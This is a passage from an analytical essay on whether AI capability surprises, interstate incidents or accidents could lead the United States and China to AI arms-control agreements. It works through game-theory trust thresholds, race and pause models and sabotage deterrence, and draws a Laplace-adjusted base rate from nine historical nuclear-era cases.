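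Checking compliance is also a problem. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, because military and civilian systems are hard to tell apart. They expect a superintelligence project to be easier to spot, since it would need enormous data centres, but acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make their proposal harder to enforce. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors could confirm compliance only by seeing military and economic secrets.

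### How shocks move the threshold

Longterm Wiki's matrix becomes a trust dilemma if the lone defector gets 3 instead of 5. If p is the probability that the rival cooperates, defecting is then worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2 and cooperating is worth 3p + 1, so restraint is the better choice when p is above 1/2. The wiki's 50% threshold is therefore correct for this modified matrix, but not for the wiki's original.

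The threshold depends on two differences. Let a be what a state loses by holding back when its rival races, here 2 − 1 = 1. Let b be what it loses by racing when its rival holds back, here 4 − 3 = 1. As long as both are positive, restraint pays when

p > a ÷ (a + b)

A shock can change either difference, as these invented examples show:

| Change to the trust dilemma | Restraint pays when p is above |
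|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 |
| Mutual racing looks worse (2 falls to 1.5) | 0.33 |
| Winning alone looks better (3 rises to 3.8) | 0.83 |
| Being left behind looks worse (1 falls to 0) | 0.67 |
| Mutual racing looks worse and winning alone looks better | 0.71 |
| Winning alone becomes better than mutual restraint (above 4) | never |

Suppose that each government thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back, and that without a shock this is enough for both to hold back. A frightening accident would make this restraint more secure by lowering the chance each government needs to one-third. A breakthrough that made victory look more valuable would raise it to 83% and start a race, even though neither government had become less trustworthy. If racing while the other held back became worth more than mutual restraint, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust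 could prevent a race.

The fifth row matters most for capability surprises because an advance can be both alarming and attractive. In this example, the attraction has the larger effect, so the threshold rises from 50% to 71% even though both governments now consider a race more dangerous. Officials may sincerely say that an advance frightened them and still respond by spending more on AI.

Payoffs such as 3.8 are not measurements of what real governments value, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on anything in such a matrix except the order of the outcomes. The table reliably shows which way a change pushes states, but not how far. The two governments may also have different thresholds, and mutual restraint requires both to be above their own.

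The formula also helps explain why communication agreements are easier to reach than restrictive ones. Both *a* and the threshold are close to zero for an incident-reporting channel, but they can be much higher for a training cap.

### The size of the lead

A two-by-two matrix treats the rivals as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model in which one state can be ahead. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone if the racer wins. They then ask how costly a loss of control must be before a pause is in a state's own interest. They measure this cost, C, against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. If the rival is pausing, a state should pause too when

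C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both states behave the same way. The symbol σ stands for technological uncertainty, and it is high when nobody knows whether superintelligence can be built. A mutual pause is stable only if C is high enough for both states. Putting numbers into the formula gives these minimum values:

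| Situation | Minimum C for a stable mutual pause |
|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all, moderate uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.76 |
| The same, but with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.59 |
| Low uncertainty and a smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.81 |
| Low uncertainty, winner takes all, and the leader has a 73% chance of winning | 2.79 |

A breakthrough that convinced both governments that superintelligence was achievable would move them from the first row to the second, and the required cost would double. If it also put one state clearly ahead, the cost would have to reach 2.79, because the trailing state has the most to gain from a sprint. A capability surprise could therefore make a pause harder to sustain even if both governments fear losing control as much as before.

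The states race if C is below the minimum, and they may still race above it. In the second row, racing remains stable alongside pausing until C reaches about 8.9, so the states are in a trust dilemma between the minimum and that value. If one state has a large lead, the model also allows an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call subversion, in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe and the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

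Their model is played only once, so it does not show how long a pause would last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement over time and finds that it can expire. In its example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a state that secretly broke the agreement could advance. After 24 months, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up, leaving the leader less time to detect the cheating and respond.

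The agreement remains worthwhile as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's illustrative scenario, this holds for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The mechanism does not depend on these figures. A shock might persuade two governments to pause, but it would not give them the cheap and reliable inspection they need to keep the pause going for long.

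### Who has the breakthrough, and who gets the blame

Suppose an American company makes a breakthrough with obvious military uses. Winning alone now looks more valuable to Washington, and being left behind looks worse to Beijing. Both changes raise the threshold for restraint, which is a good reason to expect racing after a breakthrough by one side, as Longterm Wiki's diagram shows.

The leader could try to reassure its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) analyses how a state about to gain a decisive advantage might signal that it would not use that advantage against another state's sovereignty. It could make a commitment that would hurt it to break, or make a large immediate sacrifice that a state with aggressive plans would refuse to make. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that much could bind the United States once it had such an advantage, because international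 pressure would no longer work on it. If so, its rivals would have little reason to believe a promise of restraint.

A Chinese breakthrough that closed the gap may make both sides more willing to sign an agreement but less able to rely on it. Under the formula of Roussel and colleagues, the minimum cost for a stable pause would fall from 2.79 to 1.59, because the weaker state would no longer need a desperate sprint. But in Gan's model, an agreement between more equal rivals is harder to police. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

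The most promising surprise is one that reveals a danger without giving either government an advantage, such as evidence that terrorists could use widely available models to make biological weapons. Fearon suggests that the United States and China could share an interest in keeping such abilities from spreading, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. But he expects this to be extremely difficult, because the same research has enormous peaceful benefits. An agreement could therefore be limited to sharing warnings, without restricting the models.

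Surprises also affect how well governments think they understand each other. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty about rivals' abilities and intentions, and that fast but visible progress could be stabilising. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, replies in effect that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. A capability surprise raises both concerns, because progress is fast and has just proved hard to foresee.

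After an incident between states, blame affects both their trust in each other and the threshold of trust they need for restraint. Suppose each government will hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. Each puts that chance at 40%, so both are racing. Then a military AI system malfunctions and nearly starts a war. If both sides blame the technology, mutual racing looks worse to them and the threshold falls to 33%, so 40% is now enough for restraint. But if each suspects the other of a deliberate attack, its estimate might fall to 20%. Both would then keep racing, even though they had learned that racing was more dangerous than they thought.

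This example suggests that an accident is a better trigger for an agreement than an attack, and that governments need a quick way to tell the two apart. Most actual incidents between states have been deliberate cyber operations, which the example suggests are less helpful triggers.

### Sabotage as a third response

States can also respond to a rival's progress by stopping it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that great powers will disable any project that could give another state superintelligence, for fear that the rival will use it against them or lose control of it. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If states expect others to sabotage a reckless project, they have little reason to start one.

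*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a system in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects may be the default if they do nothing else. The attacks could range from hacking a training run to destroying data centres with missiles. The system would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and disrupt it.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives a probability for each:

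- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- China therefore carries out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.25. The 25% is one researcher's judgement, but unlike with most published estimates, readers can disagree with a particular step and see how much that changes the result. It is also not the chance of an agreement, because American development might slow in response to threats alone, with nothing signed. But Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for American ones, so sabotage could end in a negotiated slowdown.

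Critics doubt each step. China might not expect disaster. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that Beijing could be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then copy it and put it to better use. In that case espionage would be more useful than sabotage. If Chinese leaders did consider an attack, they would have trouble deciding when to act, because AI progress has no single event comparable to a nuclear launch. The United States could add computing power gradually, without ever giving them an obvious moment to intervene. Delaney answers that vague limits can still deter, as when Russian pilots stay cautious near NATO airspace without knowing exactly what would get them shot down.

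Sabotage may also only delay the work, because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, better chips and algorithms will eventually reduce the need for huge data centres. More worryingly, they argue, if companies made their systems very hard to hack, missiles might be the only option left, and a state that misread what was happening inside a data centre could fire on it. Deterrence also requires every important decision-maker to understand the threat in advance, which is far from certain for a doctrine proposed in 2025.

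The probabilities of the two triggers are not independent, because a capability surprise could provoke sabotage of a data centre, which would be a serious incident between states over AI. Separate percentages do not show this link, or that the incident would probably come when trust was already low.

### Policy windows and risk awareness

Real governments overlook some dangers and respond to others only when a policy is ready, whereas game theory treats a state as a single decision-maker that notices a shock and recalculates. The political scientist John Kingdon described how governments come to act in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of American domestic policy. He distinguished three largely independent streams: problems (conditions that officials see as needing action), policies (solutions that specialists have worked out) and politics (including public mood,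 elections and changes of government). Large changes become possible when the three come together in a policy window, which usually closes quickly.

A shock acts mainly on the problem stream. It may also change the political mood, but it can't produce a tested inspection system in a few weeks. Officials in a hurry tend to take whatever proposal is ready, which favours hotlines over training limits. A treaty also requires policy windows to be open in two countries at once, a difficulty that Kingdon's domestic cases did not have. An American election could close one window before Chinese officials had agreed on a position.

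Some researchers focus on when concern becomes strong enough, whatever caused it. They use the term "risk awareness moment" for the point after which an audience is so worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible, though not inevitable. The audience could be senior officials, company staff or the general public. A single disaster might cause such a moment, but so might an influential person's speech or a gradual build-up of evidence.

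The researcher who introduced the term in 2023 also estimated the chance of serious negotiations between the United States and China on an agreement to prohibit dangerous training runs. The estimate was only about 40%, even if officials and the public in both countries had become deeply worried and advocates pushed hard. It multiplies a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted by a 70% chance that negotiations with China would then begin. The researcher expected signing to take about four years from the moment of awareness, with a likely range of two to eight.

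These numbers are personal judgements made several years ago, but they are still among the few estimates of how likely states are to respond with a restrictive agreement. The delay matters as much as the 40% probability. If a shock created the necessary concern in 2028, the most likely signing date would be 2032. In a forecast that ended in 2030, the shock would count as a failure even if it later led to an agreement.

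### What makes a warning shot effective

The 2026 framework of eight conditions for an effective warning shot is more detailed, and it concerns superintelligence in particular:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event can plausibly happen |
| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment |
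| Unexpected | It contradicts what the audience believed |
| Attributed to AI | People think AI caused it, whether or not it did |
| Producing backlash | People turn against further AI development |
| Response available | A developed policy already has well-placed supporters |

Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. An event that has become likely is usually less surprising, and a series of small attacks may accustom people to a danger before a large one occurs. The final condition is a version of Kingdon's policy stream, and governments and researchers can do more about it in advance than about the others.

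The framework treats military events as unlikely to move states toward restraint. Armed forces have brought AI into command and targeting gradually and mostly in secret, so there may never be a sudden moment for the public to react to. Commanders have also found the systems useful, and if a rival caught up, they would probably want better AI rather than less of it. Armed robots policing a crowd would make a much stronger impression on the public, but people might blame the police or the manufacturer instead of AI research. In Ukraine, the authorities present ground robots as a way to save soldiers' lives, which encourages other countries to buy them.

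A sudden improvement in drone software could alarm defence officials even if the public barely noticed. Suppose one upgraded drone could defeat ten older ones with the same hardware. The government that owned it would see an opportunity, while opposition to AI development would come mainly from countries that knew they had fallen behind. As with the one-sided breakthrough in the game models, this shock would fail to produce restraint because the state best placed to slow down would be the least willing to.

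Cyberattacks meet several of the conditions better. An attack that cut off fuel or electricity would be sudden and hard to ignore, and investigators can sometimes recognise an AI agent by the speed of its work. But people notice disruption to daily life, so a technically brilliant attack with brief effects could go almost unnoticed. Backlash is the hardest condition to meet, because even if people don't put all the blame on the enemy government, companies can argue that defenders need the same AI as attackers. Perhaps only repeated, severe disruption would persuade people that AI-assisted defence was not working.

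These verdicts are about stopping the development of superintelligence, which is a demanding goal. An event that fails as a warning shot for that goal can still lead to an agreement. For example, two governments can agree on a hotline without public anger at AI, as long as they see that they might misread the next malfunction as an attack.

One reason for more optimism is that restraint may not depend on a single event, because successive scares, improved policies and changes in public debate could build on one another. Roussel and colleagues argue that this has been happening since 2023. They cite expert statements about extinction, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes as signs that leaders see losing control as increasingly damaging, which in their model makes a pause rational. RAND's Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General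 Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

The evidence that perceptions have changed is weaker than the theory. The polls that Roussel and colleagues cite are of Americans, and most of their examples of government action come from the United States and its allies. Setting up a safety institute also requires much less of a government than a pause does. They offer almost nothing on what Chinese leaders believe, although their model requires both governments to perceive a high enough cost.

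However, one alarmed government might be enough to start negotiations. It could offer the other trade concessions, for example, to make restraint worthwhile for a state that was not especially afraid of AI. Alarm may also spread. The researcher who proposed the idea of risk awareness moments was about 70% confident that if American officials had such a moment, their Chinese counterparts would have one within a year, because both would see the same events and each would notice how seriously the other was taking them.

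## What past surprises, crises and accidents led to

Game theory suggests that a breakthrough by one rival will usually lead to racing, and that a frightening event will lead to restraint mainly when both sides see the same danger and have a policy ready. Nine well-known events since 1945 offer a rough test: three capability surprises, three clashes between states and three nuclear accidents.

### Capability surprises between rivals

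The United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities in August 1945. Stalin already knew about the American project from his spies, but after Hiroshima, everyone knew what the weapon could do. Within a year, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority with its own inspectors. The United States offered to give up its bombs, but only once that system was running. The United Nations backed the plan in December 1946, but the Soviet Union refused it, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

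The plan called for the most demanding measures from the start, combining inspection with limits on development. It also required more of the Soviet Union, which was behind and would have had to admit inspectors and stop developing its own bomb while the Americans still had theirs.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American analysts had expected. In the race model by Roussel and colleagues, a smaller gap between rivals makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, but the United States responded to the Soviet test by seeking a new lead. A committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to build one either. President Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950.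 The Americans tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviets followed in 1953. Truman never offered Moscow the pledge, so nobody knows whether Stalin would have considered it.

The results were more mixed in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States quickly produced its own versions of both. But EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes that a treaty on nuclear testing also became more attractive. President Eisenhower, who had resisted a test ban in his first term, supported one enthusiastically in his second.

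In the summer of 1958 an international conference of experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a test ban. Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, and the Soviet Union accepted. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union carried out no full-scale nuclear tests for nearly three years. Talks on a permanent treaty stalled over inspections and collapsed after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960.

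Sputnik probably did not cause this pause. Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* attributes Eisenhower's support to his worries about the cost of the arms race and to public fear of radioactive fallout, which had nothing to do with satellites. The new missiles did increase the danger of surprise attack, but a separate conference on that subject in Geneva in 1958 broke up without a result.

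### Crises between states

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, is the most famous case of a crisis followed by agreements. On June 20, 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. On August 5, they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

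Both governments had wanted something like the hotline, a teletype link, before the crisis. According to the history published with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created it, the United States proposed rapid communication between heads of government in April 1962. The Soviet Union proposed better communication in July, but only as part of a plan for general disarmament. In December, soon after the crisis, the United States suggested a set of smaller measures, including the link, that the two sides could adopt one at a time. The crisis helped them separate the link, which both wanted, from general disarmament, on which they could not agree.

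The test ban also had a long history. Moscow first proposed one in 1955 as part of a package that Washington was certain to reject. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested banning only atmospheric tests, which could be detected without inspectors. Moscow refused, and the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962.

Soviet policy on a nuclear test ban changed after the Cuban missile crisis. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections, but the Americans wanted more. In July 1963 he withdrew the offer and accepted a limited ban instead. Negotiators in Moscow settled the text in ten days.

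They could work that fast because the treaty avoided the hardest problem, inspection, and left weapons development alone. Kennedy promised his military chiefs an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories to win their support. Kimball and Boese conclude that the treaty greatly reduced fallout but moved testing underground, where it continued for three decades. It also weakened public pressure for a complete ban by removing the most visible part of the arms race. The treaty was restrictive, but on the ladder of AI agreements it belongs with bans on particular uses, well below a cap on training.

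The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement took much longer. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, several months after a serious collision. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, which credits the talks' practical nature and low political profile.

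The agreement prohibits simulated attacks and shining lights at the bridges of the other side's ships. It also requires the navies to exchange information about incidents through their attachés and to meet every year. The Federation of American Scientists stresses that the agreement does not affect the size or weaponry of either navy, so the closest step on the AI ladder is incident notification. In 1985 the U.S. Navy secretary said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The two navies were still meeting yearly in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

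Dangerous encounters were not Moscow's only reason for negotiating. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) identifies three reasons for the agreement: fear that a future incident would escalate, the growing similarity of the two sides' surveillance operations, and the general easing of tension known as détente. As the Soviet navy expanded from a coastal force into a global one, its ships increasingly needed the same protection as American ones. Each government also tried to shape the rules to suit its wider strategy. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?* argues that the agreement changed the form of their competition without easing the tension.

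Those three conditions were largely missing on April 1, 2001, when an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on the island, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. China said the American plane had suddenly veered into the fighter, and demanded an apology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001), the Chinese pilot had apparently misjudged a close pass meant to impress or intimidate the Americans.

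No new agreement followed, and military contacts stopped for more than a year. The two countries already had a 1998 agreement for discussing safety at sea and in the air, though its rules were vaguer than the Soviet–American ones. Redden and Saunders argue that China harassed surveillance ships and planes to discourage such missions, not because rules were missing, and that its leaders thought they could manage the risk of escalation. Making these encounters safe would have removed the pressure China wanted to apply.

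Rules for such encounters came 13 years after the fatal collision, following a milder incident. In August 2014 a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American P-8 patrol plane, but nobody was hurt. In November the two defence ministries signed two memoranda, one of them on safe behaviour at sea and in the air. The National Interest's *MOUs* reports that the near miss energised American officials who wanted results in time for a summit that month.

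### Nuclear accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but none pressed for a treaty, because the accident had exposed American failures that the United States could fix itself. The US nuclear industry founded a body to inspect and compare its plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear organisation, began offering safety reviews to countries that asked for them.

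The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, and Moscow admitted it only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, states adopted two binding conventions through the IAEA. One requires a country to warn others quickly about an accident that could affect them, and the other organises emergency help. Although binding, both are communication agreements, because neither limits the reactors a country may build.

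After Chernobyl, the world's nuclear operators set up an international association modelled on the inspection body that the American industry had created after Three Mile Island. An event that leads to no agreement can therefore still leave behind something that makes a later agreement easier.

The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments responded with a non-binding action plan, probably in part because the conventions on warning and assistance already existed. Similarly, once two governments have a channel for AI incidents, a later shock would count as a success only if it pushed them to a more demanding agreement.

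### Conditions that favoured agreement

A comparison of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl with the discovery of the ozone hole and the COVID-19 pandemic found that shocks were more likely to lead to international agreements when five conditions were already in place:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| An existing institution | The IAEA had experts and treaty drafters whom both Cold War blocs accepted |
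| Clear attribution | Scientists could trace the fallout to one Soviet reactor |
| Cross-border harm | Fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe |
| Aligned politics | The Reagan administration came to support a strong ozone treaty |
| A ready solution | Chemical companies had substitutes for ozone-destroying gases |

The ozone case is the most relevant one for restrictive agreements. Scientists warned in 1974 that common industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, and the chemical industry fought regulation for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited production of the gases. The treaty eventually eliminated 98% of the substances it covered, compared with 1990 levels. But by the time it was signed, DuPont, a leading manufacturer, expected to profit from the alternatives.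 No company can yet sell a profitable substitute for the most powerful AI models, so a similar limit on AI would be much more costly to accept.

Wilkinson and colleagues reach similar conclusions from the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. The financial crisis produced the most international governance. It wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values, and governments responded with the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world financial system, and the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. The crisis hurt all the major economies at once, specialists understood how the damage spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers to act. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

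WannaCry is the closest of the three to an AI-related international incident. The malicious program locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to release them. It forced British hospitals to cancel appointments and operations and cost the health service £92 million. Investigators later blamed a group linked to North Korea. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but hardly any new international governance followed.

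Wilkinson and colleagues explain this by saying that no international institution had the authority or a prepared procedure to respond. That is probably only part of the explanation, because even a better institution would have needed the co-operation of the suspected attacker, North Korea, which had little reason to give it. More hopefully, they find that the attack helped states clarify that hospitals and similar services should be off limits, although governments had begun to write down such norms at the United Nations by 2015.

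COVID-19 shows that enormous shared harm does not guarantee cooperation between states. Estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The World Health Organization already existed, but it could not enforce anything. Governments competed for vaccines, and the United States and China argued over where the virus came from. Countries adopted a binding pandemic agreement in 2025, more than three years after deciding to negotiate one, but the United States is not part of it.

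Wilkinson and colleagues draw the lesson for AI that a crisis affecting every major power equally offers the best chance of comprehensive rules. They also think a narrow technical crisis may be easier to coordinate on, because experts can handle it informally. Both can be true if the agreements have different aims. A narrow crisis would favour a hotline between technical agencies, while limits on training would probably need a crisis that frightened heads of government.

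With so few cases and five conditions, almost any outcome is easy to explain afterwards. A fairer test applies the conditions to cases the comparison did not use. They fit Hainan reasonably well, since the two governments disagreed about blame and their politics were not aligned. They fit the Incidents at Sea Agreement less well, because two navies negotiated it directly without an established international body. An institution like the IAEA may therefore be needed to bring dozens of countries together quickly, but not for a deal between two.

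Aligned politics seems to explain most of the difference in outcomes among the cases between rivals. It was present in 1972 and missing in 1949 and 2001. Forecasters will find this condition the hardest to judge in advance. Even in past cases, people who know that two governments signed an agreement may infer from the signing alone that their politics were aligned.

### Did the crises cause the agreements?

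Many writers credit crises with bringing about agreements, though a crisis may only hasten one that leaders already wanted. Miller's *Nuclear Perils in a New Era* describes the crises and near misses of the early Cold War as the spur for decades of arms control. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* says it was no coincidence that the US-Soviet hotline came so soon after the Cuban missile crisis.

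In *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control?*, Bidgood (2024) examined past nuclear crises and found that the evidence does not support the belief that they lead to arms control. Arms control followed some crises and not others, depending on what leaders had believed beforehand. Kennedy strongly supported arms control long before the Cuban Missile Crisis, so the crisis gave him an opportunity to act on a view he already held. In *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World*, Bidgood (2025) warns that a president who trusted more in deterrence could respond to the same crisis by building more weapons.

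Glenn Seaborg, who led the US Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy, remembered events differently. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes him recalling that after the crisis Kennedy was "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known". But Seaborg was comparing Kennedy with other presidents, and Kennedy had proposed the atmospheric test ban more than a year before the US discovered the missiles, so the dates support Bidgood's account of Kennedy.

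Khrushchev's earlier position, however, cannot explain the treaty, because he rejected a ban on atmospheric tests in 1961 and accepted one in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis is an obvious reason for the change, though protests against fallout and Moscow's worsening quarrel with China may also have mattered. Since an agreement needs both governments, a shock could be decisive by persuading the more reluctant one.

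The war scare of 1983 can support either view. That November, NATO held a nuclear exercise called Able Archer. Some historians think Soviet leaders feared it was cover for a real attack, while others think the danger has been greatly exaggerated. When Ronald Reagan became president, he was a critic of existing arms control but was determined to move beyond the Cold War. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018) describes his growing concern during 1983 that Soviet talk of an American nuclear strike might be more than propaganda. Reagan may have learned something from the scare, but he did not sign a treaty eliminating a class of missiles until December 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power.

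More recent events give reason for caution about relying on the Cuban precedent. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Not Even Past's *Crises as Catalysts* used Cuba to argue for optimism about future US-Russian arms control. A year after the invasion, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026, as Chatham House's *The US and Russia* notes. Optimists can reply that the war is still recent and the Incidents at Sea Agreement also took years.

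*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. This helps to explain why a fright alone seldom produces an agreement. The test ban, for example, eased public worry about fallout, improved relations after the Cuban missile crisis and left American generals free to keep testing underground. An AI agreement that offered only protection from a shared danger would have fewer supporters in each government.

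Whether a crisis causes an agreement or only hastens it also affects how to score a forecast. Suppose that Washington and Moscow would have set up their 1963 hotline by 1966 even without the Cuban crisis. The crisis would then count as leading to an agreement in a forecast that ran to 1964, but not in one that ran to 1970. If AI progresses quickly, getting a hotline three years sooner could still be very valuable.

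### A base rate from nine cases

The outcomes can be turned into a rough response probability, provided that the choices behind it are visible:

| Event | Main response | Time taken | Rung reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Soviet Union rejects Baruch Plan | 16 months | None |
| Soviet atomic test, 1949 | US pursues hydrogen bomb | 5 months | None |
| Soviet missile and Sputnik, 1957 | US missile and satellite; informal pause in testing | 13 months to the pause | None, or a ban on one activity |
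| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | Hotline; test ban | 8 and 9 months | Ban on one activity |
| Naval collision, 1970 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | 25 months | Notification |
| Hainan collision, 2001 | Military contacts suspended | Immediate | None |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Domestic reform; voluntary reviews | Up to 3 years | None |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two conventions | 5 months | Notification |
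| Fukushima, 2011 | Non-binding action plan | 6 months | None |

An event counts as a success here if the states concerned signed a new agreement within five years of it. Sputnik counts as a failure for now, because the pause in testing was informal and probably had other causes. Three of the nine events were successes, and they led to five agreements. The hotline, the naval agreement and the two Chernobyl conventions are on the communication rungs, and the test ban is one rung higher. None of the five provided for mutual inspection or set a limit comparable to a cap on training.

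Three out of nine is 33%, but such a small sample could easily mislead. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple correction. It assumes that, before looking at any cases, every possible success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After observing some successes, the estimate for the next case is:

(successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

For any agreement this gives (3 + 1) ÷ (9 + 2) = 4/11, or 36%. For a restrictive agreement, where only Cuba counts, it gives 2/11, or 18%. Recoding the pause in testing after Sputnik as a restrictive agreement changes every estimate that includes it:

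| Events | Any agreement | With Sputnik recoded | Restrictive agreement | With Sputnik recoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 36% | 45% | 18% | 27% |
| Capability surprises | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Crises between states | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Accidents | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

One debatable decision doubles the estimate for capability surprises from 20% to 40%. The 20% comes entirely from the starting assumption in Laplace's rule, since none of the three past surprises counted as a success. The rule also gives the same 20% for a hotline and for a training cap after a capability surprise, although a cap is clearly harder to agree on. For the top rung, which none of the nine events reached, it gives 1/11, or 9%.

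The estimate also depends on how cases are coded and on the deadline. Many proposed AI hotlines would be voluntary, so a consistent forecaster might count the non-binding action plan that followed Fukushima as an agreement. Counting both Fukushima and Sputnik as leading to agreements raises the estimate for any agreement from 36% to 55%. Shortening the deadline to 18 months instead excludes the naval agreement and lowers the estimate to 27%.

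Even if every case were coded correctly, nine cases would leave a wide range of uncertainty. On Laplace's assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the true rate for any agreement lies between 15% and 61%. The 36% estimate is close to the 40% response probability implied by Longterm Wiki's figures, but many other guesses would also have fit within this range.

### Forgotten crises

Those calculations suffer from selection bias, because the nine events are on the list for being famous and are not a fair sample. People remember the Cuban Missile Crisis partly because a hotline and a treaty followed it. Crises that led to nothing are easier to forget, so the success rate among remembered cases is higher than the rate among all crises.

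The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Do more nukes really mean more nuclear crises?* (2015) counts six Soviet nuclear alerts, four in the 1960s, one in the 1970s and one in the 1980s. If one of these was the Cuban missile crisis and the other five led to no agreement, adding those five to the crises between states would reduce the estimate for any agreement in that group from 60% to 30%, and for a restrictive agreement from 40% to 20%. Checking the history of each alert might change these numbers, but few people who cite Cuba as a precedent mention the other alerts.

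Some near misses stay unknown to the public for years. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear ‘Close-Calls’ Prove Deterrence No Guarantee for Peace* (2026) reports that during the Cuban missile crisis, an American missile crew on Okinawa received what seemed to be genuine launch orders, and the senior officer stopped the launch after noticing discrepancies. The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that people involved in close calls have reasons to underreport them and occasionally to exaggerate them. Nobody can therefore be sure how many crises to count when calculating how often crises lead to agreements.

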